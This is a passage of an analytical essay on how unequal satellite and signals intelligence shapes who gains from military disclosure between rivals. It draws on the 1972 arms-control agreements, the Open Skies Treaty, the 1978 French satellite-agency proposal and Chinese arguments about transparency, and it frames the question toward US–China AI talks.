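# Unequal satellite and signals intelligence, and who gains when rivals disclose: from arms control to US–China AI

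## How rival states watch each other, and what disclosure can add

Rival states sometimes agree to tell each other about their armed forces. They exchange lists of weapons, warn of missile tests, or let the other side's officers visit a base. They usually do this to make limits on weapons checkable and to reduce the chance that a misreading starts a war. *Disclosure* here means any information a state deliberately gives a rival in one of these ways. Both sides normally disclose the same categories of information, but they may not gain equally, because they start with different knowledge.

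Suppose two rivals, A and B, consider swapping figures for their mobile missiles. A has satellites that photograph B's bases every day, and its analysts already put the number of B's missiles between 90 and 110. B has few satellites and puts A's number between 50 and 300. If both hand over true figures, A narrows a range of 20 to a single number and B narrows a range of 250. B gets most of the *information gain*, the amount by which disclosure reduces the receiver's existing uncertainty, so A's generals may well question whether to sign. But A can check B's figure against its photographs, while B has to take A's largely on trust, so B's gain may be less useful than it looks. With better weapons, A might also be able to do more damage with a small new fact than B could with a large one. Soviet and American negotiators argued over versions of this problem for decades, and it arises again with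 AI, the subject of a US–China dialogue in 2026.

### What the instruments can and cannot observe

A's satellites are part of its *national technical means* (NTM), the diplomatic term for a state's own instruments for watching another state from outside. In *The Costs, Risks, and Benefits of Arms Control*, Krass (1996) counts imaging satellites and aircraft, antennas and code-breaking, radars, seismographs, radiation monitors and underwater sonar as NTM. Governments developed most of these to follow enemy forces and get warning of an attack. During the Cold War, Krass notes, arms controllers treated NTM as a free good because the satellites would have flown anyway.

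An optical satellite can photograph whatever is in the open in daylight and clear weather, such as missile silos, runways, submarines at a pier or the foundations of a new factory. Imaging radar can record similar things at night and through cloud. Analysts also use indirect signs. American analysts, for example, learned to recognise particular Soviet missiles and bombers from their shipping crates. But neither kind of image shows what is under a roof, and because orbits are predictable, the other side can move a weapon indoors before the satellite passes. Analysts can count launchers and bombers in photographs, but not the warheads or bombs inside them.

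Signals interception collects radio traffic, radar emissions and other transmissions. Even when messages can't be decrypted, the pattern of who transmits to whom, and when, can reveal how military units are organized. Missile tests were an especially useful target. A missile in a test flight radios performance data to the ground, and anyone who intercepts this telemetry can estimate the missile's throw-weight, which limits the size of the warheads it could carry. Encrypting the telemetry prevents this, and antennas can't pick up orders sent by buried cable or courier.

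Radars track missiles, aircraft and satellites along their paths, which lets analysts check their reading of the telemetry. Infrared satellites, which the United States has flown since 1970, detect the heat of a launch. Both reveal almost nothing about a missile that stays in storage. Seismic sensors also mainly detect events. They register underground explosions and help analysts distinguish them from earthquakes, though with less confidence when the explosion is smaller. In August 1997, a tremor near Russia's Arctic test site on Novaya Zemlya at first looked like a secret nuclear test. Analysts used data from monitoring stations to locate it offshore, in the Kara Sea, and identify it as an earthquake.

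Nearly all of this equipment fails to detect intentions and software changes. A regiment leaving its barracks for an exercise looks much like one leaving for an attack, unless an intercepted message reveals the plan. Software changes are even harder to detect, because an aircraft with a new targeting program has the same shape, heat and radar echo as before. Krass credits American NTM with a "remarkably accurate picture" of other states' military capabilities, a claim that covers equipment and forces but mostly not intentions.

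### The 1972 agreements

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty restricting defences against ballistic missiles and an Interim Agreement freezing their numbers of long-range missile launchers. Neither agreement gave inspectors the right to enter the other country. Under Article XII of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), each side used its own national technical means (NTM) to check the other's compliance, in a manner consistent with international law. To make this workable, each side promised not to interfere with the other's NTM and not to use deliberate concealment that impeded them. Neither side had to change its current practices in construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul, so a shipyard that had always worked under a roof could keep it.

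Article V of the Interim Agreement, reprinted by the Aerospace Corporation (2021), contains the same promises and exemption. The physicists Garwin and Sagdeev credit the missile-defence treaty with setting the precedent of expressly accepting this kind of watching and banning interference with it.

The negotiators also chose limits that suited the instruments, mostly on things a satellite can count or measure. Each side could have up to a hundred interceptor launchers in a permitted area. Around the capital it could have radars in at most six complexes, each no more than three kilometres across. The treaty banned mobile land-based systems. An agreed statement attached to the treaty, which FAS (the Federation of American Scientists) has online, restricts powerful radars but exempts those that track objects in space or serve as NTM. NTM therefore covered more than cameras in orbit.

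Yet the treaty deliberately leaves NTM undefined. Covert satellites supplied a sizeable share of what Washington knew about the Soviet Union, and details of their sharpness or timetable would have helped Soviet commanders decide what to hide and when. Moscow had its own reasons for silence. Melvin Laird, the American defense secretary, warned the White House in June 1972 that public recognition of satellite photography could disturb the Soviet government, which had kept its own capability secret. President Jimmy Carter did not publicly acknowledge American photographic reconnaissance from space until October 1978. This secrecy made accusations awkward, because a government that wants to prove a violation has to decide how much of its evidence to release, and every picture gives the accused some idea of how good the cameras are.

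No bilateral treaty of this kind protects American and Chinese satellites from each other. The U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet*, current as of July 2026, lists several Chinese ground-based lasers that can disrupt, degrade or damage satellite sensors. *SpaceX Launches US Spy Satellites Amid Growing China Space Threat* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that China tested a weapon fired from a satellite in late October. Soviet and American negotiators could build later disclosures on an existing promise to leave each other's instruments alone, but American and Chinese negotiators would probably have to agree on that promise first.

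### Kinds of disclosure, from least to most intrusive

Disclosure starts when a state volunteers something, so merely refraining from hiding a silo does not count. The arms-control agreements of the following decades contain a rough progression of ways to disclose.

1. Voluntary explanation. The 1972 treaty set up a Standing Consultative Commission, where either side could raise an ambiguous activity and the other could supply information "on a voluntary basis". The giver keeps full control over what it reveals.
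2. Declarations and data exchanges, in which each side lists the numbers, types and locations of its weapons. The receiver learns what the owner says is under the roofs, though it has only the owner's word for it.
3. Notifications of particular events. Under the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, a state about to destroy tanks tells the others how many, of what type, where and when.
4. Displays for the other side's satellites. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces, which abolished a whole class of American and Soviet missiles, had a provision of this sort, which Krass calls "enhanced NTM". The owner opens roofs and brings weapons into view on request, and American satellites examined Russian bases for SS-25 missiles in this way six times a year. The surveillance flights of the Open Skies Treaty belong at about this level too.
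5. Inspections under an annual quota. Foreign officers visit a limited number of sites. In the European treaty they recorded the serial numbers of tanks before destruction and checked them against the wreckage afterwards.
6. Permanent monitoring. Under the 1987 treaty, American inspectors watched the gates of a missile plant at Votkinsk in Russia, and their Soviet counterparts did the same at Magna, Utah.

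The higher steps are not always better value. Krass cites an average cost of about $60,000 for an American inspection under the 1987 treaty. The two permanently monitored plants cost the United States around $12.4 million a year, roughly ten times as much as a year's full quota of inspections, and Krass doubts that the added benefit justified the expense. Hosting an inspection generally costs more than conducting one, because the host must prepare the base to keep legitimate secrets hidden, assuming that most of the visitors are trained intelligence personnel. These preparations reflect what theorists call the transparency–security trade-off, in which access good enough to show compliance may also expose weaknesses that a rival can exploit.

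How much disclosure adds for a state that already has good satellites depends on whether the two sources are substitutes or complements. They are substitutes if having one lowers the value of the other. In the example, A would then get little from B's list because the photographs have already given it most of the information. They are complements if having one raises the value of the other, as when a list gives A's analysts something specific to look for. Krass believes that NTM and cooperative measures have always been complements, but concedes that this is an informed judgement because the data do not allow an estimate of the trade-off at the margin.

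No one has published a comparison of the secrets gained and lost through inspections. The Office of Technology Assessment, then a research arm of the US Congress, looked for a net assessment of the sensitive information exchanged in inspections and reported that it was not privy to one. Krass thinks such a comparison is unlikely to exist, because the gains and the risks have no common unit. Claims that one side came out ahead therefore rest on particular cases.

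### American and Chinese satellites today

The example above, in which one side has nearly all the satellites, never quite fit the Soviet–American rivalry and fits the U.S.–China one poorly. The U.S. Space Force counts more than 510 Chinese satellites capable of intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, with optical, multispectral, radar and radio-frequency sensors. It expects them to improve China's ability to detect American aircraft carriers, expeditionary forces and air wings.

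In 2022 the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, counted 250 such satellites, double the number in 2018, according to Defense One (2022). The DIA's latest report gives more than 510 as of July, according to 林 (2026), in *美國防情報局：中國衛星艦隊三年增三倍 天基武器成新威脅*, a Taiwanese news story. That is roughly four times the implied 2018 total of about 125. But the Pentagon's China report of December 2025 already gave "over 510", according to SatNews (2025). China launched many satellites in between, so the later figure may be an old one carried forward, and the true number could be higher.

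American figures are vaguer. The National Reconnaissance Office, which builds and operates the country's spy satellites, had launched more than 200 satellites "over the past few years" by April 2026, according to NRO (2026). Many of them belong to a new network of smaller spacecraft, first launched in 2024. A later NRO statement mentions "hundreds of satellites now on orbit", and Greenwood reports a sixteenth launch for the network on December 5. 林 also quotes Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, who puts the American fleet at 643, compared with 298 in 2018, and says that China's growth has recently slowed. But his total apparently includes both combat and weather satellites, so it can't be compared with the Chinese 510. The Chinese count is also problematic, because many nominally commercial or civil satellites can also supply the People's Liberation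 Army (PLA), China's armed forces.

China seems to have closed most, and possibly all, of the gap with the United States in numbers. American assessments differ on the rest. RAND's *Blind Spot Indicators for Space* (2026) describes an eroding American military advantage in space, which implies that some of it remains. *How Innovative Is China's Space Industry?* (Scherer, 2026), a study by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, finds China closing the overall gap. *China leads in GPS-style, reconnaissance and anti-satellite abilities, US report says* (Kong, 2026) reports that the same study puts China ahead in reconnaissance.

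Counting satellites can also mislead. In the 1990s, Krass writes, budget cuts were reducing the American imaging and signals constellations and their ground stations by almost half, while better sensors and computers let the same number of satellites gather nearly ten times as much data. Public sources offer no comparable measure of how well the United States or China breaks codes or turns pictures into sound judgements. The United States may still know more about Chinese forces than China knows about American ones, but satellite counts no longer show that it does.

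### Strength, knowledge and openness

The stronger of two rival states is not necessarily the better informed or the more secretive, though arguments about who gains from disclosure often treat these as fixed roles that go together. Strength depends on forces, and a count of forces doesn't show which state knows more about the other. In the class of missiles that the 1987 treaty abolished, for example, the Soviet Union had 1,846 to destroy and the United States 846. A weaker state can also borrow or buy satellite intelligence. Ukraine uses a Western commercial radar satellite for intelligence on Russian forces, according to the U.S. Space Force, and Russian private military companies have bought satellite images from a Chinese firm.

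Openness refers to what a society reveals in the ordinary course of its affairs, through budgets, court cases, scientific papers, newspapers and parliamentary hearings. It requires no agreement with a rival, and the rival can benefit without a satellite. In 1996, for example, Krass, a physics professor, published an estimate of about $7 billion for the annual budget of the National Reconnaissance Office, one of the most secretive agencies in Washington, along with the likely price of a large satellite, which a foreign embassy could have read for free. An open state may still be better informed than a closed rival if its own intelligence collection is good enough, and the rival may remain poorly informed if it distrusts the published material or lacks people to read it.

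Each of these differences suggests a different loser from an equal exchange. If knowledge matters most, the better-informed side gives more than it gets. If military strength matters most, the weaker side has more to fear, because its rival can act on what it learns. If openness matters most, the closed side gives up more, because the open side has already published much of its share. Knowledge is the hardest of the three to assign to a country as a whole. A state can know the position of every silo its rival has dug but almost nothing about the software in the rival's command posts, so it may be the better-informed side in one exchange and not in the next.

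## The argument that disclosure mainly helps the side with weaker intelligence

Suppose, though, that one state clearly is the better informed about whatever the two have agreed to disclose. There is a simple argument that it will come off worse. Critics in Washington used it for years against the Open Skies Treaty, under which 34 states let each other's unarmed aircraft photograph their territory. Brookings (2016), in *The case for Open Skies*, summarises their view before disputing it: because the United States has sophisticated satellites, Russia benefits more from the treaty's transparency. Spelled out, the reasoning goes like this:

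1. The better-informed side receives a declaration that mostly confirms what it has already worked out from its satellites and antennas.
2. Its rival, which had been guessing, gets an answer.
3. The rival gives up little secrecy in return, because the other side could already see most of what it is now declaring. The better-informed side gives up secrets it had until then managed to keep.

An exchange that looks equal on paper, site for site or flight for flight, would then transfer knowledge mostly in one direction.

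### An example with 100 or 300 launchers

In the example of A and B, A has the good satellites. Each side thinks the other is equally likely to have 100 or 300 missile launchers. A's intelligence about B is right 90% of the time, while B's intelligence about A is right 60% of the time, little better than a coin toss. Because both numbers were equally likely to begin with, an intelligence report of 300 launchers leaves A 90% sure of the larger number and B only 60% sure. If both sides then declare their true numbers, A eliminates a 10% chance of being wrong and B eliminates a 40% chance.

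Another way to measure the gain is in bits, information theory's unit of uncertainty. One bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. If someone has a probability *p* of being right about a question with two possible answers, the remaining uncertainty is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). That comes to 0.47 bits for A and 0.97 bits for B, and a truthful declaration removes all of it. B therefore gains about twice as much as A in bits, compared with four times as much in errors avoided. A planner who must build a defence against either 100 or 300 missiles should care about the errors if every wrong guess does the same harm. Bits are the more general measure because they don't depend on how anyone will use the answer.

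In this simple version, the third step isn't really a separate reason, because B's loss of secrecy is the same 0.47 bits that A gains in knowledge. It becomes a separate reason only if a state values keeping a secret more or less than its rival values learning it.

The example also makes some generous assumptions, one of which is that states declare honestly. Suppose instead that a state with 100 launchers always admits it, while a state with 300 declares 100 half the time. A declaration of 300 is then believable, but a declaration of 100 is true only two times out of three. B's intelligence is too weak to catch the lies. If A declares 100 and B's analysts report 300, B should still think 100 somewhat more likely (57%), so it believes every lie. A has better intelligence, so if its analysts report 300 when B declares 100, it can be 82% confident that B is lying.

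| | A (right 90% of the time) | B (right 60% of the time) |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty before disclosure | 0.47 bits | 0.97 bits |
| Chance of error before disclosure | 10% | 40% |
| Chance of error after truthful disclosure | 0% | 0% |
| Chance of error if half of the larger forces lie | 7.5% | 25% |

Lying cuts B's gain from 40 percentage points to 15 and A's from 10 to 2.5, but B still gains more. The argument therefore still holds with a fair amount of dishonesty, at least with these numbers. But if every large force declared 100, neither side would learn anything.

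The example also treats mistakes as equally damaging to A and B. If A loses more than four times as much from a mistake as B does, perhaps because A has the weapons to act on a correct answer and B doesn't, A gains more from the exchange despite its better satellites.

Finally, the argument requires the declaration and the intelligence to be substitutes, meaning that they reveal the same fact. Satellites can't count how many warheads each missile carries. If A and B declare that number, A's advantage mostly disappears and the two gain about equally. The example also leaves out complements, which are declarations that make A's satellites more useful.

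It also includes only two states, whereas a real agreement may have many members, some of which may have no satellites.

### The rules of the Open Skies Treaty

The Open Skies Treaty is the best-documented case. President Eisenhower proposed mutual surveillance flights in 1955, but Moscow refused. President George H. W. Bush revived the idea in May 1989. Negotiators first planned an agreement between the two Cold War alliances, then switched in 1991 to one among individual states. The United States, Canada and 22 European countries signed the treaty in Helsinki on 24 March 1992, and it entered into force on 1 January 2002, according to Woolf's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2021), a briefing for the US Congress.

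The *Treaty On Open Skies* (Government of Canada, 2002) let a member fly over any point of another member's territory, including military bases. The visiting member had to give at least 72 hours' notice before arriving and submit its proposed route at least 24 hours before the flight. The host could suggest changes for weather or safety but could not put a place off limits. Flights did have to stay ten kilometres away from the border of any state outside the treaty. Host officers flew along, and the host could insist on supplying the aircraft.

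The Open Skies Treaty limited the resolution of the aircraft's sensors, which is the smallest gap at which two objects on the ground still show up as separate. The limit was 30 centimetres for still and video cameras, 50 centimetres for infrared scanners and three metres for radar. Bell and Wier (2019), in *Open Skies Treaty*, describe this as just good enough to distinguish a tank from a truck, and well below the state of the art even in 1992. All sensors had to be commercially available to every member, and the aircraft could not carry equipment for collecting signals intelligence. The flights therefore gathered much the same kind of information as an imaging satellite, but with worse cameras, so for a state with good satellites they were close to a pure substitute for what it already had.

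The crew could not transmit pictures during the flight, and officials from both countries watched the film go into sealed containers. The host country got a copy. Any other member could request and buy copies too, so Portugal could buy pictures from a Russian flight over Nebraska.

Each member also had a yearly quota of flights it had to accept, and it could not fly more missions than its quota. The United States had a quota of 42, as did Russia and Belarus, which the treaty counted as one party. Germany, France and Britain had 12 each, and Portugal had two. The members then negotiated who would fly over whom. In the first distribution, the United States got eight flights over Russia and Belarus, which got only four over the United States. Russia and Belarus got another 22 over Canada and European countries. No European ally had a flight over the United States.

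### What the Senate expected in 1992

When the US Senate held hearings on the Open Skies Treaty in September 1992, officials and experts broadly agreed that the United States and Russia would learn little new about military forces from its flights, since both had capable reconnaissance satellites (Woolf 2019, *The Importance of the Open Skies Treaty*). The treaty's critics later made a different forecast. In terms of the example, the witnesses' view would put both countries at something like 90%, so neither would learn much or gain a large advantage over the other.

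They expected the information to go mainly to the other members. John Hawes, the chief American negotiator, told the senators that for most of those members the flights would be a "very significant enhancement" of what they could learn about their neighbours' forces. He argued that the United States would benefit indirectly, because better-informed allies would feel more secure and Europe would be calmer.

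Some senators and witnesses worried about what the flights would reveal about the United States to treaty members that had no satellites, and about pictures leaking to governments or groups outside the treaty. They weren't concerned about Russia, which could already photograph American territory from space. Woolf calls their concern "almost quaint" now that anyone can buy satellite images, but it is still a sensible application of the third step. A state loses little by showing a rival something the rival has already seen, but it may lose a good deal if a copy reaches someone who hasn't.

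Other senators complained about the cost of putting cameras on aircraft to photograph what American satellites already photographed, and the Pentagon cut its planned fleet from three aircraft to two. The Senate still approved the treaty with no opposing votes.

### The warnings about Russia

By the mid-2010s, American officials were less sure that Russia's satellites made the flights redundant. Russia was replacing its film cameras with digital ones, and some in the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies feared that these would help it fill gaps in its satellite coverage. That situation is much closer to the example, with the United States still at 90% and Russia falling towards 60%.

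The strongest warning came from Lieutenant General Vincent Stewart, director of the Defense Intelligence Agency. In February 2015 he told a House committee that the treaty "was designed for a different era" and offered to say more in a closed hearing. In March 2016 he testified that digital techniques let Russia collect "incredible foundational intelligence on critical infrastructure, bases, ports, all of our facilities", and that this gave Russia a significant advantage.

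Admiral Cecil Haney, who led Strategic Command, the headquarters for American nuclear forces, was more cautious. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Russia's Open Skies Flights Prompt DIA "Concern"* (2015), he said in 2015 that the flights did not significantly affect his command's capabilities. A year later he said he was concerned about "any ability of another nation to learn more about our overall critical infrastructure". He was worried about exposure but, unlike Stewart, did not claim that the flights gave Russia an advantage over the United States.

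There are good reasons to doubt that the advantage was large. The digital cameras had to meet the same 30-centimetre limit as the film ones. Brookings reports that State Department and Joint Chiefs of Staff officials said the switch from film added no new capability. The United States was also buying digital cameras of its own. Bell and Wier point out that Russia could have applied the same image processing to commercial satellite pictures, which by then were sharper than anything the treaty permitted. In 2016 Vice Admiral Terry Benedict, who ran the Navy's submarine-missile programme, said the flights had "only incremental value" beyond Russia's other sources. The historian James Cameron quotes this remark in Good Authority's *The U.S. plans to withdraw from the Open Skies treaty* (2020) against the later charge that Russia was using the flights to choose targets, and adds that it was hard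 to judge how serious the charge was without more detail from the government.

What Stewart wanted to say in closed session may have been more persuasive, but nobody outside the room can assess it. In *Stay in the Open Skies Treaty…For Now*, Brookes (2020) of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, asked for a full counterintelligence assessment of the Russian flights and measures of what the American ones achieved, both of which would have helped. As things stood, one senior officer said that Russia was gaining a lot and another said it was gaining very little, and neither published figures.

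### What American flights over Russia were worth

Defenders of the treaty often cited the number of flights. According to State Department figures cited by Brookes, the United States flew 18 missions over Russia in 2019, and Russia flew eight over the United States. For 2020, the United States was allocated 21 flights and Russia seven. Over the life of the treaty, the United States flew nearly three times as many missions over Russia as Russia flew over the United States.

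This shows that Washington wanted the flights, but it doesn't refute the argument, which is about how much each side learns from a flight. If Moscow learned four times as much from each mission as Washington did, the same ratio as the errors in the launcher example, three times as many American flights would not quite make up the difference. The United States also completed only 64% of its scheduled missions over Russia in 2017. Its aircraft were nearly 60 years old and kept breaking down.

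A better reply is that aircraft could do things satellites couldn't. A satellite follows a fixed orbit, while an aircraft can take a route that suits the mission and may get a usable picture on a day when cloud hides the ground from space. Bell and Wier cite a State Department fact sheet for the claim that treaty aircraft became the best tool for imaging significant parts of Russia, which the senators of 1992 had not foreseen. They also argue that the flights gave Russia less time to hide things, because a country can predict a satellite pass three or four days ahead but gets only 24 hours' notice of a treaty flight. This slightly overstates the treaty's advantage. The host learned the route only a day ahead, but it knew a flight was coming at least three days before the crew arrived, and *The Open Skies Treaty* notes that this was long enough to suspend a sensitive exercise.

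If aircraft added a lot to what the world's best satellites collected, they should have added at least as much to what Russia's weaker satellites collected. Defenders who say that the American flights were valuable and the Russian flights nearly worthless therefore need another reason to think Russia had less left to learn, such as the openness of American society.

A more persuasive reply is that the United States could show treaty images to other people. The launcher example leaves this out because the point is about what a government can do with a picture it already has.

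Unlike satellite pictures, treaty images gave away no secrets when Washington used them to support an accusation. They were unclassified, officers from both countries had been on board when the crew took them, and Russia had the right to a copy.

This mattered in 2014, when Russia seized Crimea and fighting began in eastern Ukraine. Between March and July, Sweden, Ukraine, the United States and other members flew 22 missions over Ukraine and south-western Russia, according to Brookes. Jim Mattis, who later became defense secretary, wrote that the images were "a key visual aid" in American talks with both allies and Russia about the crisis. American analysts may have learned little or nothing from the images, but their government could now show evidence for what it had previously only been able to assert. Bell and Wier think this was especially useful after the faulty American claims about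 Iraq, which had left many governments unwilling to take Washington's word.

*How a US withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty would benefit the Kremlin*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, says that the treaty partly closed the gap between the big powers and members that had no satellites. Critics answered that by the late 2010s these members could buy commercial images or ask Washington for its own. Commercial images had become cheap, but regularly ordering new ones of a chosen place could still be too expensive for a small defence ministry. Buyers also could not be as sure that nobody had altered them as they could with images taken under the treaty. Countries that asked Washington would get only what it chose to release.

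Flight data for 2002 to 2019 suggest that the treaty was largely about these countries. *What the United States loses by quitting the Open Skies treaty*, a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article reposted by Nukewatch, reports the results of the researchers Alexander Graef and Moritz Kütt, who obtained the data from a NATO source. About 94% of all flights were over European states, including Russia. Russia and Belarus made more than 87% of their flights over Europe and Canada. The exchange between Washington and Moscow, which took up nearly all of the American debate, was a small part of what the treaty did.

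### The American withdrawal and what followed

Russia also disclosed less than it had promised. From 2010 it refused flights close to its border with Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two breakaway regions of Georgia that it treats as independent states. In 2014 it limited flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 kilometres, reportedly after a Polish aircraft had zigzagged across it and disrupted civilian traffic. In September 2019 it turned away a flight over a large military exercise. The United States retaliated with limits on Russian flights over Hawaii and Alaska. In February 2020, however, Russia let an American, Estonian and Lithuanian mission exceed the Kaliningrad limit.

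These restrictions strengthened the critics' case by further reducing the value of an exchange that already gave the United States little. The country would also soon need about $250 million for new aircraft and digital cameras, money that Senator Tom Cotton wanted to spend on combat forces. In May 2020 the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave the treaty, and the withdrawal took effect on 22 November.

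Mikhail Ulyanov, a Russian envoy in Vienna, had complained a few weeks earlier that NATO members would keep passing pictures of Russia to a United States "free of our overflights". Russia then demanded that the remaining members of the Open Skies Treaty promise not to share their images with Washington, and said it expected to keep flying over American bases in their countries. When they rejected these conditions, Russia announced in January 2021 that it would leave the treaty as well. The Biden administration decided that May not to rejoin, and Russia's exit took effect in December.

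If the United States really had nothing to learn from treaty pictures, Russia had little reason to care whether the Americans received them. Russia may have wanted a pretext to leave, or may have objected to the one-sidedness more than to any particular photograph. Still, it gave up a treaty under which it could have kept almost nine-tenths of its flights, which is hard to explain if it cared only about how much it learned.

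### The French proposal for a satellite agency

Long before they got Open Skies, states without satellites had asked for something more ambitious, an international agency that would watch the world from orbit. The French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, proposed it to the United Nations on 25 May 1978. In a memorandum, the French Government (1978) noted that only two countries collected such information and that they could look wherever and whenever they liked. It wanted to put satellite observation "at the service of the international community".

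The agency would help check compliance with disarmament agreements and investigate suspicious situations. It would start with a centre for processing images supplied by the satellite powers, then add ground stations to receive data directly from those powers' satellites, and eventually acquire satellites of its own. To protect sovereignty, France proposed that the agency could investigate a state only with that state's consent, unless the Security Council took up the matter, and could monitor an existing agreement only if all the parties accepted.

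The proposal was popular. *Peacekeeping Satellites* (Dorn, 1987) reports that the General Assembly approved a preliminary study in 1978 by 121 votes to none, with 18 abstentions from the Soviet bloc and the United States. Both superpowers abstained again on a fuller study in 1979. In 1982 the Assembly voted 126 to 9, with 11 abstentions, to ask for practical arrangements. This time the Soviet Union and its allies voted against, and the United States abstained.

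The United Nations' *Monitoring of Disarmament Agreements and Strengthening of International Security* (1979) contains governments' written replies. Austria complained most directly, blaming much of the distrust between states on the "de facto exclusion of almost all States" from observing nuclear forces that threatened everyone. Egypt wanted to take part in the study, and Spain wanted safeguards to stop members from using the data against each other. Only the United States and Cuba rejected the idea outright.

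The United States replied that the agency was "neither feasible nor desirable". It argued that members would never agree on where to point the satellites or how to interpret the pictures, and that the cost might equal the entire UN budget. It also objected that handing over raw data "could compromise the capabilities of the systems involved" and make it easier to evade agreements. According to Dorn, the Soviet Union objected that the agency would set up monitoring without any link to disarmament, and that its legal status was unclear.

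Some of these objections were reasonable, particularly the one about cost. But the voting is also what the information-gain argument would predict. The countries that knew least about other states' forces wanted the agency, while the two that knew most had little to gain from it and an advantage to lose. The CIA's *International Political Implications of Public Release of Selected Satellite Imagery or Information*, a secret interagency memorandum from January 1979, warned that if the United States published some of its satellite pictures, it would undermine its arguments against the French plan and might draw attention to the "superpower monopoly".

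It also matters who else receives a disclosure. The same memorandum predicted that Moscow would react most sharply if the United States released pictures of Soviet territory that might be militarily useful to China. The Soviet government knew that the Americans had such pictures and had accepted in 1972 that they would go on taking them, but releasing the pictures would also give them to China, which had weaker satellites.

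The votes are weaker evidence of how much the other countries would have given for the information. Supporting a study required almost nothing of them, and 21 of the 38 governments that replied did little more than express approval. By 1982 the Netherlands still liked the principle but doubted that the agency was practical. As of Dorn's account in 1987, the General Assembly had not formally considered the proposal since 1983.

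Open Skies eventually gave these countries a smaller version of what they had wanted, and avoided the American objection about compromising satellites. It used commercially available cameras, so the United States could help its allies photograph Russian bases without revealing how well it could see them from space.

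## The Chinese argument that disclosure helps the stronger side

American critics of Open Skies worried that Russia would learn more from the flights than the United States did. Chinese officers and scholars who object to disclosure usually worry instead about what a stronger rival could do with the information. They argue that a strong state can frighten others by showing its forces, while a weak state that does the same reveals how little it has and where to strike. If they are right, an equal exchange favours the stronger side even when the weaker side learns more.

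### Statements by Chinese officers and scholars

Lu Yin, a lieutenant colonel at the PLA's National Defense University, set out the argument at length in *Military Transparency involving China and the United States* (Lu 2012), written for a conference in Berlin. Great powers, Lu wrote, have usually made the rules about military openness and used them to contain weaker rivals. Lu argued that openness can help a military giant like the United States deter others, while a weaker country can deter by staying vague. If the stronger side demands equal openness about capabilities, the weaker side feels less safe and refuses. Lu had been blunter in 2009, telling a state newspaper that "obviously, transparency is in favor of the strong, as deterrence". *China's Emerging Debate on Military Transparency* (Kardon 2010) collects this remark and many similar ones.

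*The Science of Military Strategy*, an authoritative Chinese military text, recommends large reviews, joint exercises and military visits as ways "to display clearly one's deterrent force". It accepts that a state may publicise its strategy and strength, but only if no military secrets leak. Major General Luo Yuan of the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's main research institute, said in 2007 that the degree of openness must suit the international situation of the time. Two years later he said that China showed its forces in exercises and parades, while the United States "practices transparency through wars". He has a point, because a war demonstrates that weapons and troops work, which a parade can't. A country that rarely fights therefore finds it harder to deter others by being open.

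In *Strategic Transparency*, an article for the state-run weekly Beijing Review, Teng Jianqun (2012) of the China Institute of International Studies also warned that weaker countries become "even more vulnerable if their limited military resources are exposed". He used a story from the classic novel *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*, in which the statesman Zhuge Liang saves an almost undefended fortress by making a formidable enemy believe it is full of ambushes. An honest declaration of his troops would have been fatal. However, a competent spy inside the walls would also have exposed the bluff, so the story is a poor model for anything a satellite can count.

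These writers accept some openness. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Chinese Perspectives on Transparency and Security* (2003) describes a paper in which Zhu Mingquan and Bo Yan distinguish a state's defence doctrines from technical and operational information about its weapons. They think it is more dangerous to be ignorant of a rival's intentions than of its weapons, and that China has always stated its intentions clearly. Teng applied this argument to nuclear weapons. China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 never to use them first, so he thought it mattered little how many it had or where they were.

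But a rival can't verify a promise of this kind, and policies change. Teng also wrote in 2012 that China was concentrating on its economy and would not spend heavily on enlarging its nuclear arsenal. That arsenal has more than doubled since 2019, according to *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang 2026). Teng may have described the policy at the time accurately, but an American planner who relied on it would have been wrong within about a decade.

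Lu's other argument, that trust must come before openness, has a similar weakness. European governments negotiated for years about confidence-building before they agreed to exchange information and admit inspectors, and Lu concludes from this that trust came first. But Lu also says that these negotiations grew out of distrust after the Cuban missile crisis, and governments can negotiate without trusting each other. In 1972 the Soviet Union and the United States promised not to hide missiles from each other's satellites, which would make little sense if trust were a precondition.

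### Mastro's study of Chinese sources

To find out how far such views extend beyond a few well-known commentators, the American political scientist Oriana Skylar Mastro evaluated over 100 Chinese sources. She wanted to explain why Beijing keeps so much secret when, in theory, poor information on either side makes war more likely. Her answer, which she calls the vulnerability hypothesis, is that rising powers tend to reject military openness because they are still vulnerable. She found four lines of reasoning that fit it:

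- The United States is inherently dangerous because it is a dominant power in decline.
- Openness raises the risk of war while one power is overtaking another.
- Openness gives the opponent operational advantages.
- Only the strong can use openness to improve deterrence.

Teng and Lu make the operational and deterrence arguments. The claims about decline and overtaking add a motive for attack. A dominant state that expects to lose its lead might prefer to fight early, and an accurate picture of its rival's forces would help it judge how long it could wait. Disclosure would then be most dangerous to China while it was catching up.

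Mastro selected sources she considered "authoritative", a label that scholars of the Chinese military usually give to official documents, army publications and the writings of serving officers. These sources are good evidence of the reasoning the PLA is willing to publish, but weaker evidence of what its commanders tell Party leaders in private. Finding four arguments that fit a hypothesis also doesn't establish how many Chinese strategists hold them.

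A government that just preferred secrecy could also use weakness as an excuse. The Diplomat's *Military Transparency Is Overrated* lists three explanations that Chinese scholars offer: trust has to come first, the weaker side needs protection, and secrecy is part of Chinese strategic culture. It supports the cultural explanation by noting that the Chinese public also has very limited access to information about its own military. Fear of an American attack explains some of that, since American officials will also see anything a Chinese newspaper prints, but probably not all of it.

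### How a state can learn less and gain more

The Chinese argument and the information-gain argument can both be right, because a state can learn a lot from a declaration without being able to use what it learns. *Usable information* is information the receiver has the means to act on, for instance by striking a target, sabotaging a factory or outbuilding a rival.

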